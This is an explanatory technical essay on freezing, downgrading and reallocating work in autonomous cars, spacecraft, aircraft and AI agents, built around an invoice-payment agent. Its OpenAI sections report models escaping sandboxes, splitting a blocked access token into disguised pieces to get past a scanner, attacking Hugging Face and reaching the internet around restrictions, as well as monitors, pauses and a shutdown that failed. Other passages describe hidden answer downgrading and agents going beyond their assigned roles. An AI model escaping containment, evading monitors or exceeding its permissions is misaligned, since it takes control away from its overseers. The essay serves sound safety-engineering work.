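On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. According to the order California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued three weeks later suspending Cruise's permits, the car came to a complete stop, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

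In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, Cruise attributed the car's second movement to its collision-detection software. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, which it responded to by moving the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so they would stay in place after a similar crash.

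Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car standing in a busy lane can cause another crash. This car had already stopped, but its software treated the stop as temporary until the car could reach a better place to stop. The car's own classification of the collision, which was wrong, was enough to trigger the second movement.

A ban on moving without human input, as in the UN regulation, would have kept the car where it was. It would also keep a car on a tram track or in front of a fire station until someone arrived. A middle course is to let the car move only if evidence from another source supports it, such as a remote operator's view of the area around and under the car. After a collision with a person, waiting a minute in the road is almost always better than moving because of a mistaken classification.

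The recordings of the second movement became important later because Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Freezing a system preserves evidence of what it did, but outsiders benefit only if they can obtain that evidence.

### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Driverless cars operated by Waymo stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service until the next day.

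According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the cars waited in the road. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. California's Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the incident.

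A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can stall. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each normally requests help once every 10 hours of driving, for a total of about 100 requests an hour. Ten remote workers can each answer 30 requests an hour, so together they can handle 300. During a power cut, each moving car requests help every half hour. The fleet now generates up to 2,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows until about 850 cars are standing still. The queue then stops growing because the 150 cars still moving generate about 300 requests an hour, which the workers can handle.

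Hiring twice as many workers would get only another 150 cars moving. Reducing the number of requests, as Waymo proposed, is more effective. Waiting at a dark junction is cautious for one car, but when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they block the road for everyone, including fire engines and ambulances.

Software agents can all stop at once, for example when they depend on one bank connection or one provider's model. If a person has to lift each freeze, the company should estimate how many freezes could happen in the same hour, because the daily average is a poor guide to that number.

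### A spacecraft that keeps its radio on

An aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop, and a spacecraft that switched everything off could get too cold, lose power or permanently point its antenna away from Earth. Spacecraft engineers therefore build in a safe mode, which halts the mission's ordinary work but maintains power, temperature control, pointing and radio contact.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing stored data and saving commands for the flyby. The onboard autopilot switched to the backup computer, suspended scientific observations and re-established contact with Earth. Controllers had no signal for about 80 minutes.

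Radio signals took about nine hours to reach the probe and return, so controllers could not have guided it through the emergency, but they did decide when it could resume work. They traced the problem to a timing conflict in the commands and confirmed that no similar operation would occur during the rest of the flyby. The probe resumed its observations on 7 July. NASA judged the scientific loss to be minor, but if a similar halt had happened on 14 July, the mission would have missed its only close look at Pluto.

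After the shutdown, the controllers had enough information to find the cause, and the probe could still receive new commands. A software agent can freeze in the same way. The payments stop, but the log, the alarm to the manager and the channel for a restart command keep working.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

AI developers can also freeze every agent running a particular model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

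Pausing a model cannot retract what it has already published. In one test, staff told a model to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the task's public instructions told entrants to submit them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

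In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put it back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

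To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

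A replay is a sensible condition for restarting, because it checks the repair against the failures that caused the stop. But the model may behave differently the second time, and a test built from known incidents can't show how the model will behave in new ones. OpenAI also published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. Limiting and monitoring access reduced the harm a mistaken restart could do.

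Letting the user end a pause is convenient, since the user often knows what the agent was supposed to do. It works less well when the user has made the same mistake as the agent.

For customers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sets stricter terms. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags a concern. Stopping a conversation doesn't undo earlier actions, and there is no general way to resume it. An alert marked "paused" confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, not that the agent has stopped. The company advises developers to send no further actions, keep their records and have a person compare the agent's changes with the intended work. It warns them not to retry automatically. For some types of request, OpenAI sends alerts but can't stop the conversation, and for others this monitor doesn't run.

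### The September pause and the stop that failed

OpenAI's next pauses followed a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. This let some research continue while riskier work stayed paused pending repairs.

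The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company introduced a new rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. They therefore don't have to prove misconduct before stopping a run. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

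TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an agent that found a gap in the network restrictions during a training run on 20 September and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, staff should have ended it about two hours earlier.

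Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the missing automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, so slow reaction alone does not explain the delay. People who expect dangerous runs to be stopped automatically may assume that a run is safe because it is still going. A harness can reduce this risk by displaying whether a stop order exists and whether the agent has halted.

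An agent could also need a fresh permit every ten minutes to keep running, rather than running until it receives a stop order. If the monitor or the shutdown system broke, the permits would stop coming and the agent would halt within ten minutes. But a faulty permit server would halt every agent that depended on it, causing the same kind of mass stoppage as in San Francisco.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Public accounts left some uncertainty about the scope. According to the company's report, the pause on running the models covered only tool use, "defined broadly", but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that "all inference" for these models remained stopped. Inference means running a model to produce output,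 with or without tools.

The company would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It decided not to resume training the model involved, and instead planned a new run with further alignment improvements. Business Standard reports that the company had meanwhile added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the incident.

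OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Internal use of the models resumed the same day. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The company announced the wider pause only on 25 September.

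During the red-teaming, OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses beyond the original gap, including unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and improved its shutdown systems before restarting. If it had only closed the original gap and carried on, the other weaknesses would have stayed open. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not mean that no route remains.

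Outside confirmation is limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. The decision to restart therefore rested mainly on OpenAI's own assessment, and the company had a strong commercial interest in resuming.

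OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argued that no such training run should continue without structured safety documentation. Staff would then need a documented reason to let a run continue, as well as the authority to stop one after an alarm.

### Freezing the invoice agent

A category 1 stop suits the invoice agent after the bank's timeout. The harness blocks new payments, records the $10,000 request and its key as "outcome unknown", releases the ledger and holds the payments scheduled for the next morning. It saves the agent's conversation and files, then withdraws its permission to pay. If the manager suspected fraud, the harness should block the payments and the login immediately and leave ledger repairs for later.

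The freeze should cover the invoice as well as the agent. Otherwise a clerk who sees an unpaid bill due tomorrow may pay it by hand, and the bill will be paid twice if the bank then completes the agent's delayed payment. The ledger should show that a payment may already be on its way.

How much else to freeze depends on the cause. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a day and one in 500 times out, which is about one timeout every 12.5 working days. If each timeout froze the whole agent for half a day, the company would lose about 4% of the agent's working time. Freezing only the affected invoice would delay just one payment in 500, so that is better for an isolated timeout. Five timeouts in ten minutes suggest a problem with the bank connection, and in that case the company should stop all payments until it knows more.

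A freeze also needs a deadline. If the invoice is due on Friday, the harness might alert the manager immediately and a second person on Wednesday, leaving two days to call the bank or ask the supplier for more time. Restarting the agent automatically on Friday morning would be a poor substitute for alerting people, because the agent would know no more about the first payment than when it was frozen.

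Before the agent resumes, the manager needs to find out from the bank whether the original request went through. The harness should then reread the ledger, check that the approval and the supplier's account details are still valid, and cancel any queued payment that someone has since made by hand. If the original request went through, the agent then records the confirmation. Otherwise, it sends the payment with its original key.

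## Downgrading to less capability or freedom

Downgrading lets an agent keep doing the harmless part of its work, or all of it under closer control. If an invoice agent's bank connection is unreliable, for example, freezing the agent leaves the company with invoices to read and check, though the agent could do most of that work without harm. Downgrading is also one of the few options for systems that can't stop, such as aircraft.

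### Four kinds of downgrade

An agent with fewer permissions can take fewer kinds of action. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent Codex choose which websites the agent may reach, and advises them to allow only safe HTTP methods, the types of web request meant to fetch information without changing anything.

An agent with less autonomy keeps its tools but needs a person's approval to use them. For agents that do sensitive security work, OpenAI advises developers to check every proposed tool call against the approved scope and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person reviews them. If nobody is available to review an action, the system should block it, because otherwise the agent would gain freedom whenever the reviewer was away.

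Switching to a simpler controller replaces a complicated way of choosing actions with a more predictable one. For example, a payment system might switch from a language model to a script that pays only fixed monthly bills. What counts as simpler depends on the system. *AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes a phone agent that learns shortcuts, such as a single "search" action that replaces three taps and entries. When a shortcut fails, the agent goes back to basic taps and swipes and reasons about each one, which is slower but works better on unfamiliar screens.

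With a less capable model, the agent may keep all its tools and permissions while a weaker model makes the decisions.

| Downgrade | Invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | It reads invoices and bank records but can't pay | It drafts a wrong payment, and someone sends it |
| Less autonomy | A clerk approves each payment | The clerk approves a plausible mistake |
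| Simpler controller | A script pays only fixed monthly bills | Other invoices go unpaid |
| Less capable model | A weaker model handles the same invoices | It makes more mistakes with the same authority |

A weaker model that keeps the same bank login could well be more dangerous than the model it replaced. Developers who switch models after a failure should therefore consider reducing the agent's permissions too.

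### The Simplex architecture

A neural network may drive a car more smoothly than a simple program, but nobody can prove that it will always drive safely. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described Simplex, a design that uses a complex controller most of the time without relying on it for safety. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while the systems were running.

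Engineers start with a controller simple enough to verify. In a car, it might only brake in a straight line until the car reaches its minimal risk condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that this controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does. It is less capable so that engineers can analyse and predict its behaviour.

Next, the engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. For the car, a state includes its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. If the car needs 42 metres to stop, it is inside the region when the obstacle is 60 metres away and outside when it is 30 metres away. The region must also be closed, meaning the system never leaves it once the simple controller takes over.

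On the road, the high-performance controller proposes each command, and a monitor predicts where that command would take the car by the next check. The monitor allows the command if the car would still be inside the region, and otherwise gives control to the simple controller while the car can still stop in time. When the danger has passed, the monitor can hand control back.

The high-performance controller can contain any number of mistakes without making the car unsafe, as long as the simple controller, the monitor and the sensors work and the engineers' assumptions about the brakes and the road hold. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws developed for the older 747.

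Simplex is harder to apply to language-model agents because no equation predicts the consequences of an email or a payment. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent of a recoverable region is the set of states in which no unauthorised payment has left the bank. The monitor therefore has to check each payment before the harness sends it.

### When the car has to brake

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at constant speed v, the boundary of the recoverable region is the distance the car needs to stop. If the brakes take effect after time t, the car first travels vt. If they then slow it at rate b, it takes v/b seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b).

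Handover distance = vt + v²/(2b)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared. It covers 2 metres before the brakes take effect and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must hand over when the obstacle is 42 metres away.

Speed matters most because the formula squares it. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance rises to 93 metres. If a wet road halves the braking rate, a car at 20 metres per second needs 82 metres to stop. The reaction time must also include the time between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks every half second, a car at 20 metres per second could travel another 10 metres before the monitor detects the obstacle.

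Most systems don't have such a convenient formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) divides the alternatives into three groups. Analytical approximations, like the braking rule, reduce the decision to a condition that engineers work out in advance and a computer can check quickly. Static set approximations use a fixed estimate of the safe states. Proofs on demand calculate, while the system is running, whether the simple controller could still recover. These can give the advanced controller more freedom, but they need computing time when the system has least to spare. Some fall back on a stored safe plan if the calculation takes too long.

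### Switching too early or too often

Since nobody knows the exact state of the brakes and the road, a careful engineer assumes the worst plausible case. If the engineer assumes the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the handover moves from 42 to 52 metres. The longer distance protects a car with worn brakes, but a car with good brakes will stop for a parked van that the advanced controller would have steered around at 45 metres. Unnecessary emergency braking annoys passengers and may cause a rear-end collision.

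Software agents raise the same problem. *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, warns that fixed alarm thresholds either fire too often during routine changes in traffic or miss a gradual decline. It recommends learning what normal behaviour looks like and combining signals from several stages of the agent's work, such as retrieving information, running the model and calling tools.

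A system can also switch back too soon. Suppose the car follows the 42-metre rule exactly, but brakes at 7 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. After about a quarter of a second of braking, the car has more room than the rule requires at its new speed. The monitor returns control to the advanced controller, which speeds up and soon crosses the threshold again. The car then alternates between braking and accelerating as it approaches the obstacle.

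The usual fix is a stricter threshold for switching back, which engineers call hysteresis. If the monitor returned control only when the car had 15 metres more than the braking rule required, this car would brake to a standstill about 11 metres from the obstacle and stay there until the way was clear. A minimum time in the simple mode also helps. Both measures keep the system in that mode longer than necessary, which is reasonable unless the mode itself is hazardous.

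A recent simulation study, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), shows why it's worth monitoring an action while it runs as well as before it starts. The study put a separate control layer between robot agents and the actions they proposed. The layer could allow, modify or deny an action, refer it to a person, or interrupt it once it was in progress. In randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. The rival methods were about as good at blocking actions in advance, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution.

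The layer itself detected 61.3% of those violations. This figure largely reflects the simulated detector's average sensitivity, which the researchers had set to 60%. A real robot's detector could be much better or worse. Repeated checks should help when a violation persists. If each check has an independent 60% chance of catching it, three checks have about a 94% chance, but a robot arm may hit someone before the second check.

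### Air France 447

Sometimes an autonomous system downgrades by handing control to a person. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight-control computers also changed from normal law to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, in which they would no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift and the aircraft stalled.

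The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air-accident investigator, the co-pilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up, and it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

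There was a good reason to remove the protections, because computers acting on false speed readings could have forced the aircraft into a dangerous manoeuvre. But the downgrade gave the pilots more work at the same moment as it removed the protection against their most serious mistake. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

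The warning system made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its stall readings as invalid and went silent, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning returned.

The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the computers stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. A strict rule for switching back prevents the system from rapidly alternating between modes, but here it also left the crew without the protection after the original fault had cleared.

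A simpler fallback existed in principle. The procedure for unreliable airspeed gives pilots a nose angle and an engine power setting that keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. A controller that held both for a minute would have given the crew time to work out what had happened.

A person is a safe fallback only if they have enough time, information and recent practice. The accounts clerk has more time than the co-pilots did, hours rather than minutes. But a clerk who hasn't made a supplier payment for a year may forget to check for duplicates, so the company should have its staff make a few payments by hand every week.

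### When another model answers

Developers of language models use less capable models as fallbacks to save computing power and to prevent misuse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of the model. A month later, Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a conversation with the older Sonnet 4 if a safety filter interrupted it. In 2026, both companies began to make such switches automatically.

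Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes using classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other things. When they flag a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. At the launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests on every topic. Where a flagged request goes now depends on the model and the subject.

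| Requested model | Flagged subject | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | High-risk cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High-risk cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses, and some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |
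| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | None (the request is blocked) |

When a flagged request switches a conversation to a weaker model, Anthropic's apps notify the user and label the answer with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation, in effect choosing a freeze over a downgrade.

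OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers who used GPT-5.3-Codex, says that at first only a test version of the command-line program told users when another model had answered. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days, and developers could already check their request logs to see which model had responded.

Fortune (2026) reported that, under one of Fable 5's original safeguards, Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers to people developing AI without telling them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An agent's harness can't respond sensibly to a hidden downgrade because it looks the same as poor work by the model. Anthropic has since changed its approach, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now includes some work on advanced language models among the subjects that cause a visible model switch.

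The loss of quality probably matters most on long tasks, since Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with a task's length and complexity. Anthropic also sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do, so the weaker model may answer a request that the stronger one would not. The arrangement is therefore safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill. An outside tester also found Fable 5's protection against harmful cyber requests more robust than that of Opus 4.8.

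Anthropic deliberately downgrades early. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

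Better classifiers can make fallbacks less frequent. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions included a fallback, but the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 55% in all blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic measured both reductions itself and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

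Developers who connect their own agents to Claude have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a refused request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, rather than an error. A harness that checks only for errors could treat an empty answer as a completed step. Only a safety refusal triggers fallback, so it doesn't help when the requested model is overloaded. If the fallback model is overloaded, the agent still receives the original refusal.

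If an agent switches models while an answer is streaming, the fallback model receives only the text written so far, without the first model's reasoning or tool calls. If the first model had requested a payment and the harness had sent it at once, the second model would have no record of it and might request it again. The harness should therefore wait for a complete response before it runs any tool.

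Fallback can also distort test results, because one model's score may partly reflect another model's answers. Inspect, the British government's testing tool, therefore records which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards can slow, pause or stop a task, including long agent tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but if the task runs through a developer's own software, it stops. A weaker model might be better than none for a coding project, but stopping a half-finished payment may be safer than letting a different model guess at the first one's plan.

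### Forcing a downgrade

A weaker fallback gives an attacker a reason to cause the failure that triggers it. Web browsers had this problem for years. They protect connections with a protocol called TLS, and when a connection failed, many browsers tried again with an older version, in case the website's server was out of date. An attacker on the same network could block the modern attempts until the browser used SSL 3.0, a version from 1996, even when the browser and server both supported secure versions. In 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE, which used a flaw in SSL 3.0 to recover secrets such as login cookies.

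Engineers responded by adding a signal that browsers send when they retry with an older protocol version, so that an up-to-date server can refuse the connection. They also removed SSL 3.0 from browsers, so attackers can no longer force a switch to it.

In model fallback, the developer chooses the weaker model because it is less useful for an attack, so a user who asks for malware gains nothing from the switch. A third party whose text the agent reads could benefit, however. Anthropic's classifiers examine files, web pages and search results as well as the user's message, so content the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If the weaker model is easier to deceive, a fraudulent supplier might try to trigger the switch before presenting a false invoice.

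A downgrade can last beyond the document that triggered it. For developers who have set up fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but one flagged invoice could leave a weaker model processing the invoices after it. Handling each invoice in a separate conversation would limit the downgrade to the flagged invoice.

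The TLS remedies also suggest some precautions. The harness can log every switch with the document that preceded it, and alert someone if one supplier's files cause several switches. It can require a clerk's approval for any payment that the weaker model proposes. Or the company can have no fallback for payments, so that a flagged invoice waits for a person. An attacker could then still cause delays, but could not choose which model approves a payment.

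### Falling back as difficulties accumulate

Agents also downgrade their own plans, and how they do so changes as problems mount. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients. Each model ran each task five times, for 120 runs in total. In every run, conditions worsened in three stages (light, medium and heavy), with technical faults, patients in greater need, and staffing or queue problems, while earlier failures stayed unresolved.

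| Feature of the agent's plan (of 120 runs) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Core task depends on a person | 0 | 54 | 88 |

Under light difficulty, 104 of the 120 plans included a practical workaround that still advanced the original task, such as a retry or another tool, but only 31 did under heavy difficulty. The number of plans that changed, postponed or replaced the task rose from 5 under light difficulty to 115 under heavy difficulty. One registration agent, for instance, took a patient's name verbally and stored it locally for a later handover.

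All 120 plans involved human support at the heavy stage, but only 62 made a specific request to an identifiable person or team. A general call for help can leave each staff member assuming that someone else will respond. Bai and colleagues argue that a proper handover needs a named recipient, a concrete request, the evidence, and confirmation that the recipient has accepted it.

Some agents took on more responsibility as conditions worsened. In 49 of the heavy-stage plans, the agent went beyond its assigned role. A registration agent had already done so at the medium stage, when it told a bleeding patient to keep pressure on the bandage. That may have been good advice, and the researchers did not judge whether such behaviour was appropriate. But these cases suggest that developers can't rely on a model to narrow its own role when things go wrong, so the harness has to block anything the agent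 must not do in an emergency.

The agents had no working tools, so the numbers describe written plans rather than actions. The study's later stages also removed ways of recovering by design, so some shift towards human help was inevitable. The study doesn't show when a real agent should ask for help, or whether overworked staff could give it.

### The invoice agent in read-only mode

If the invoice agent has five payment timeouts in ten minutes, the harness can switch it to read-only mode instead of freezing it. The agent still reads invoices, compares them with orders and drafts payments, but a clerk sends the money.

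The bank should enforce the restriction, since an agent that can run commands may be able to pay without its payment tool. The harness replaces the agent's login with one that can view balances and transactions but can't make payments. The ledger also becomes read-only, and the agent writes its drafts and proposed corrections to a separate folder.

Reading can have side effects too. Opening an email may mark it as read, so a clerk overlooks it, and a web request can carry confidential data in its address. The harness can give the agent copies of emails and let it visit only the bank's website.

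Unlike a frozen agent, a read-only agent can help resolve the original problem. It can check with the bank every few minutes for the missing 10,000-dollar payment and tell the clerk when it appears. Until then, the invoice stays marked "outcome unknown", and the harness rejects any draft that would pay it again.

The main drawback is the clerk's time, since checking 40 payments a day at three minutes each takes two hours. If the clerk hurries, approval becomes a formality, so each draft should appear beside the original invoice and the supplier's previous account number, not just the agent's summary. As a milder downgrade, the company could require approval only for large payments and new account numbers. If those made up four of the 40 payments, the checks would take 12 minutes, but the other 36 payments would again depend on the agent and the bank connection.

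Returning to full operation should take more evidence than downgrading, or the agent will alternate between modes whenever the connection is poor. The harness might wait until status queries have run for two hours without a timeout and a clerk has settled every payment marked "outcome unknown". But successful queries don't prove that payments work, so a clerk could approve the first ten payments before the agent pays on its own again.

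## Reallocating work and resources

When the invoice agent goes into read-only mode and a clerk sends its payments, the company has reallocated part of the agent's work. Larger systems do this automatically with a pool of agents and a dispatcher, an ordinary program that assigns each invoice to an agent and moves the work to another if that agent fails.

Suppose one of ten agents stops responding halfway through processing an invoice. The dispatcher first isolates it by sending it no more invoices and blocking its connection to the bank. The dispatcher then has to confirm that the agent can no longer act, using the same checks on logins, scripts and scheduled payments as in a freeze.

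Next, the dispatcher records that a second agent now owns the invoice and gives that agent the invoice, the approval and the harness's log of payment requests, including any still waiting for a reply. The dispatcher also checks that the second agent has room for the work, since an invoice at the back of a full queue may still miss its due date. The second agent resumes work only after these steps, and it starts by finding out what happened to any payment marked "outcome unknown".

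### When the first agent was only slow

When an agent times out, the dispatcher can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow, and a slow agent, unlike a crashed one, can interfere with its replacement. Suppose the first agent takes an invoice at 10:00 and its model provider needs three minutes to reply. At 10:01 the dispatcher stops waiting and gives the invoice to a second agent, which pays it at 10:02. At 10:03 the provider's reply arrives with an instruction to pay, and the first agent pays the invoice again. An idempotency key shared by both agents would block the second payment if the bank supports such keys, but it wouldn't stop the agents from overwriting each other's changes to the ledger.

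Engineers usually limit ownership with a lease, which expires unless the holder keeps renewing it, so a crashed agent can't hold an invoice forever. But the holder may pause for longer than the lease lasts and then carry on as if it still owned the work, as Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking*. Checking the lease just before paying doesn't solve this, because the pause can fall between the check and the payment. The network can also delay a request that the agent sent in time, as it did for about 90 seconds in one incident at GitHub.

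Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time an agent acquires the lease. If the first agent receives 33, the second receives 34, and each agent attaches its number to every request. The service receiving the requests records the highest number it has processed and rejects anything lower, so a late request with 33 fails once the service has processed one with 34. The service has to make this check itself because a paused agent can't detect that its lease has expired. Some lock software, such as Hazelcast, issues these tokens.

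A fencing token alone does not always prevent a double payment. If the first agent's payment arrives with token 33 before the service has processed any request with token 34, the service accepts it, and will later accept the second agent's payment too. The second agent should therefore first send a harmless request with token 34, so that the service rejects any later request from the first agent, and then check whether the invoice has already been paid. A bank may well not support fencing tokens. In that case the company can check the tokens in its own payment gateway, provided that no agent has another way to pay.

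Not every task needs this much protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. If two agents summarise the same invoice, the company loses only a few cents, so a simple lease is good enough for that task.

### Room for the extra work

Even a perfect handover fails if the other agents are too busy. Suppose ten agents are each busy 85% of the time, so together they have 8.5 agents' worth of work. If k of them fail and the rest share the work equally, each remaining agent's utilisation is:

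Utilisation = 8.5 / (10 − k)

Invoices queue long before utilisation reaches 100% because they arrive at irregular times. In the simplest queueing model, where each agent has its own queue, the average time from arrival to completion is the average working time divided by (1 − utilisation). The table uses an average working time of ten minutes per invoice.

| Agents lost | Utilisation of the rest | Average time per invoice |
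|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 67 minutes |
| 1 | 94% | 3 hours |
| 2 | 106% | Keeps growing |

After two losses, the remaining agents can finish only 48 of the 51 invoices that arrive each hour. The backlog grows by three an hour, or 24 over an eight-hour day. With twelve agents, the company could lose two and still run the other ten at 85% of capacity, but on a normal day the twelve would be busy only 71% of the time.

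Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for running large services, recommends the same kind of reserve. If each group of servers can handle 5,000 requests per second and the peak load is 19,000, Google plans for six groups, two more than the peak load requires. Without a reserve, moving work can spread the failure. In another example, one group handles 1,000 requests per second until a second group fails and the load rises to 1,200. The first group's servers then run out of resources and start to crash, and the group completes far fewer than 1,000 requests per second.

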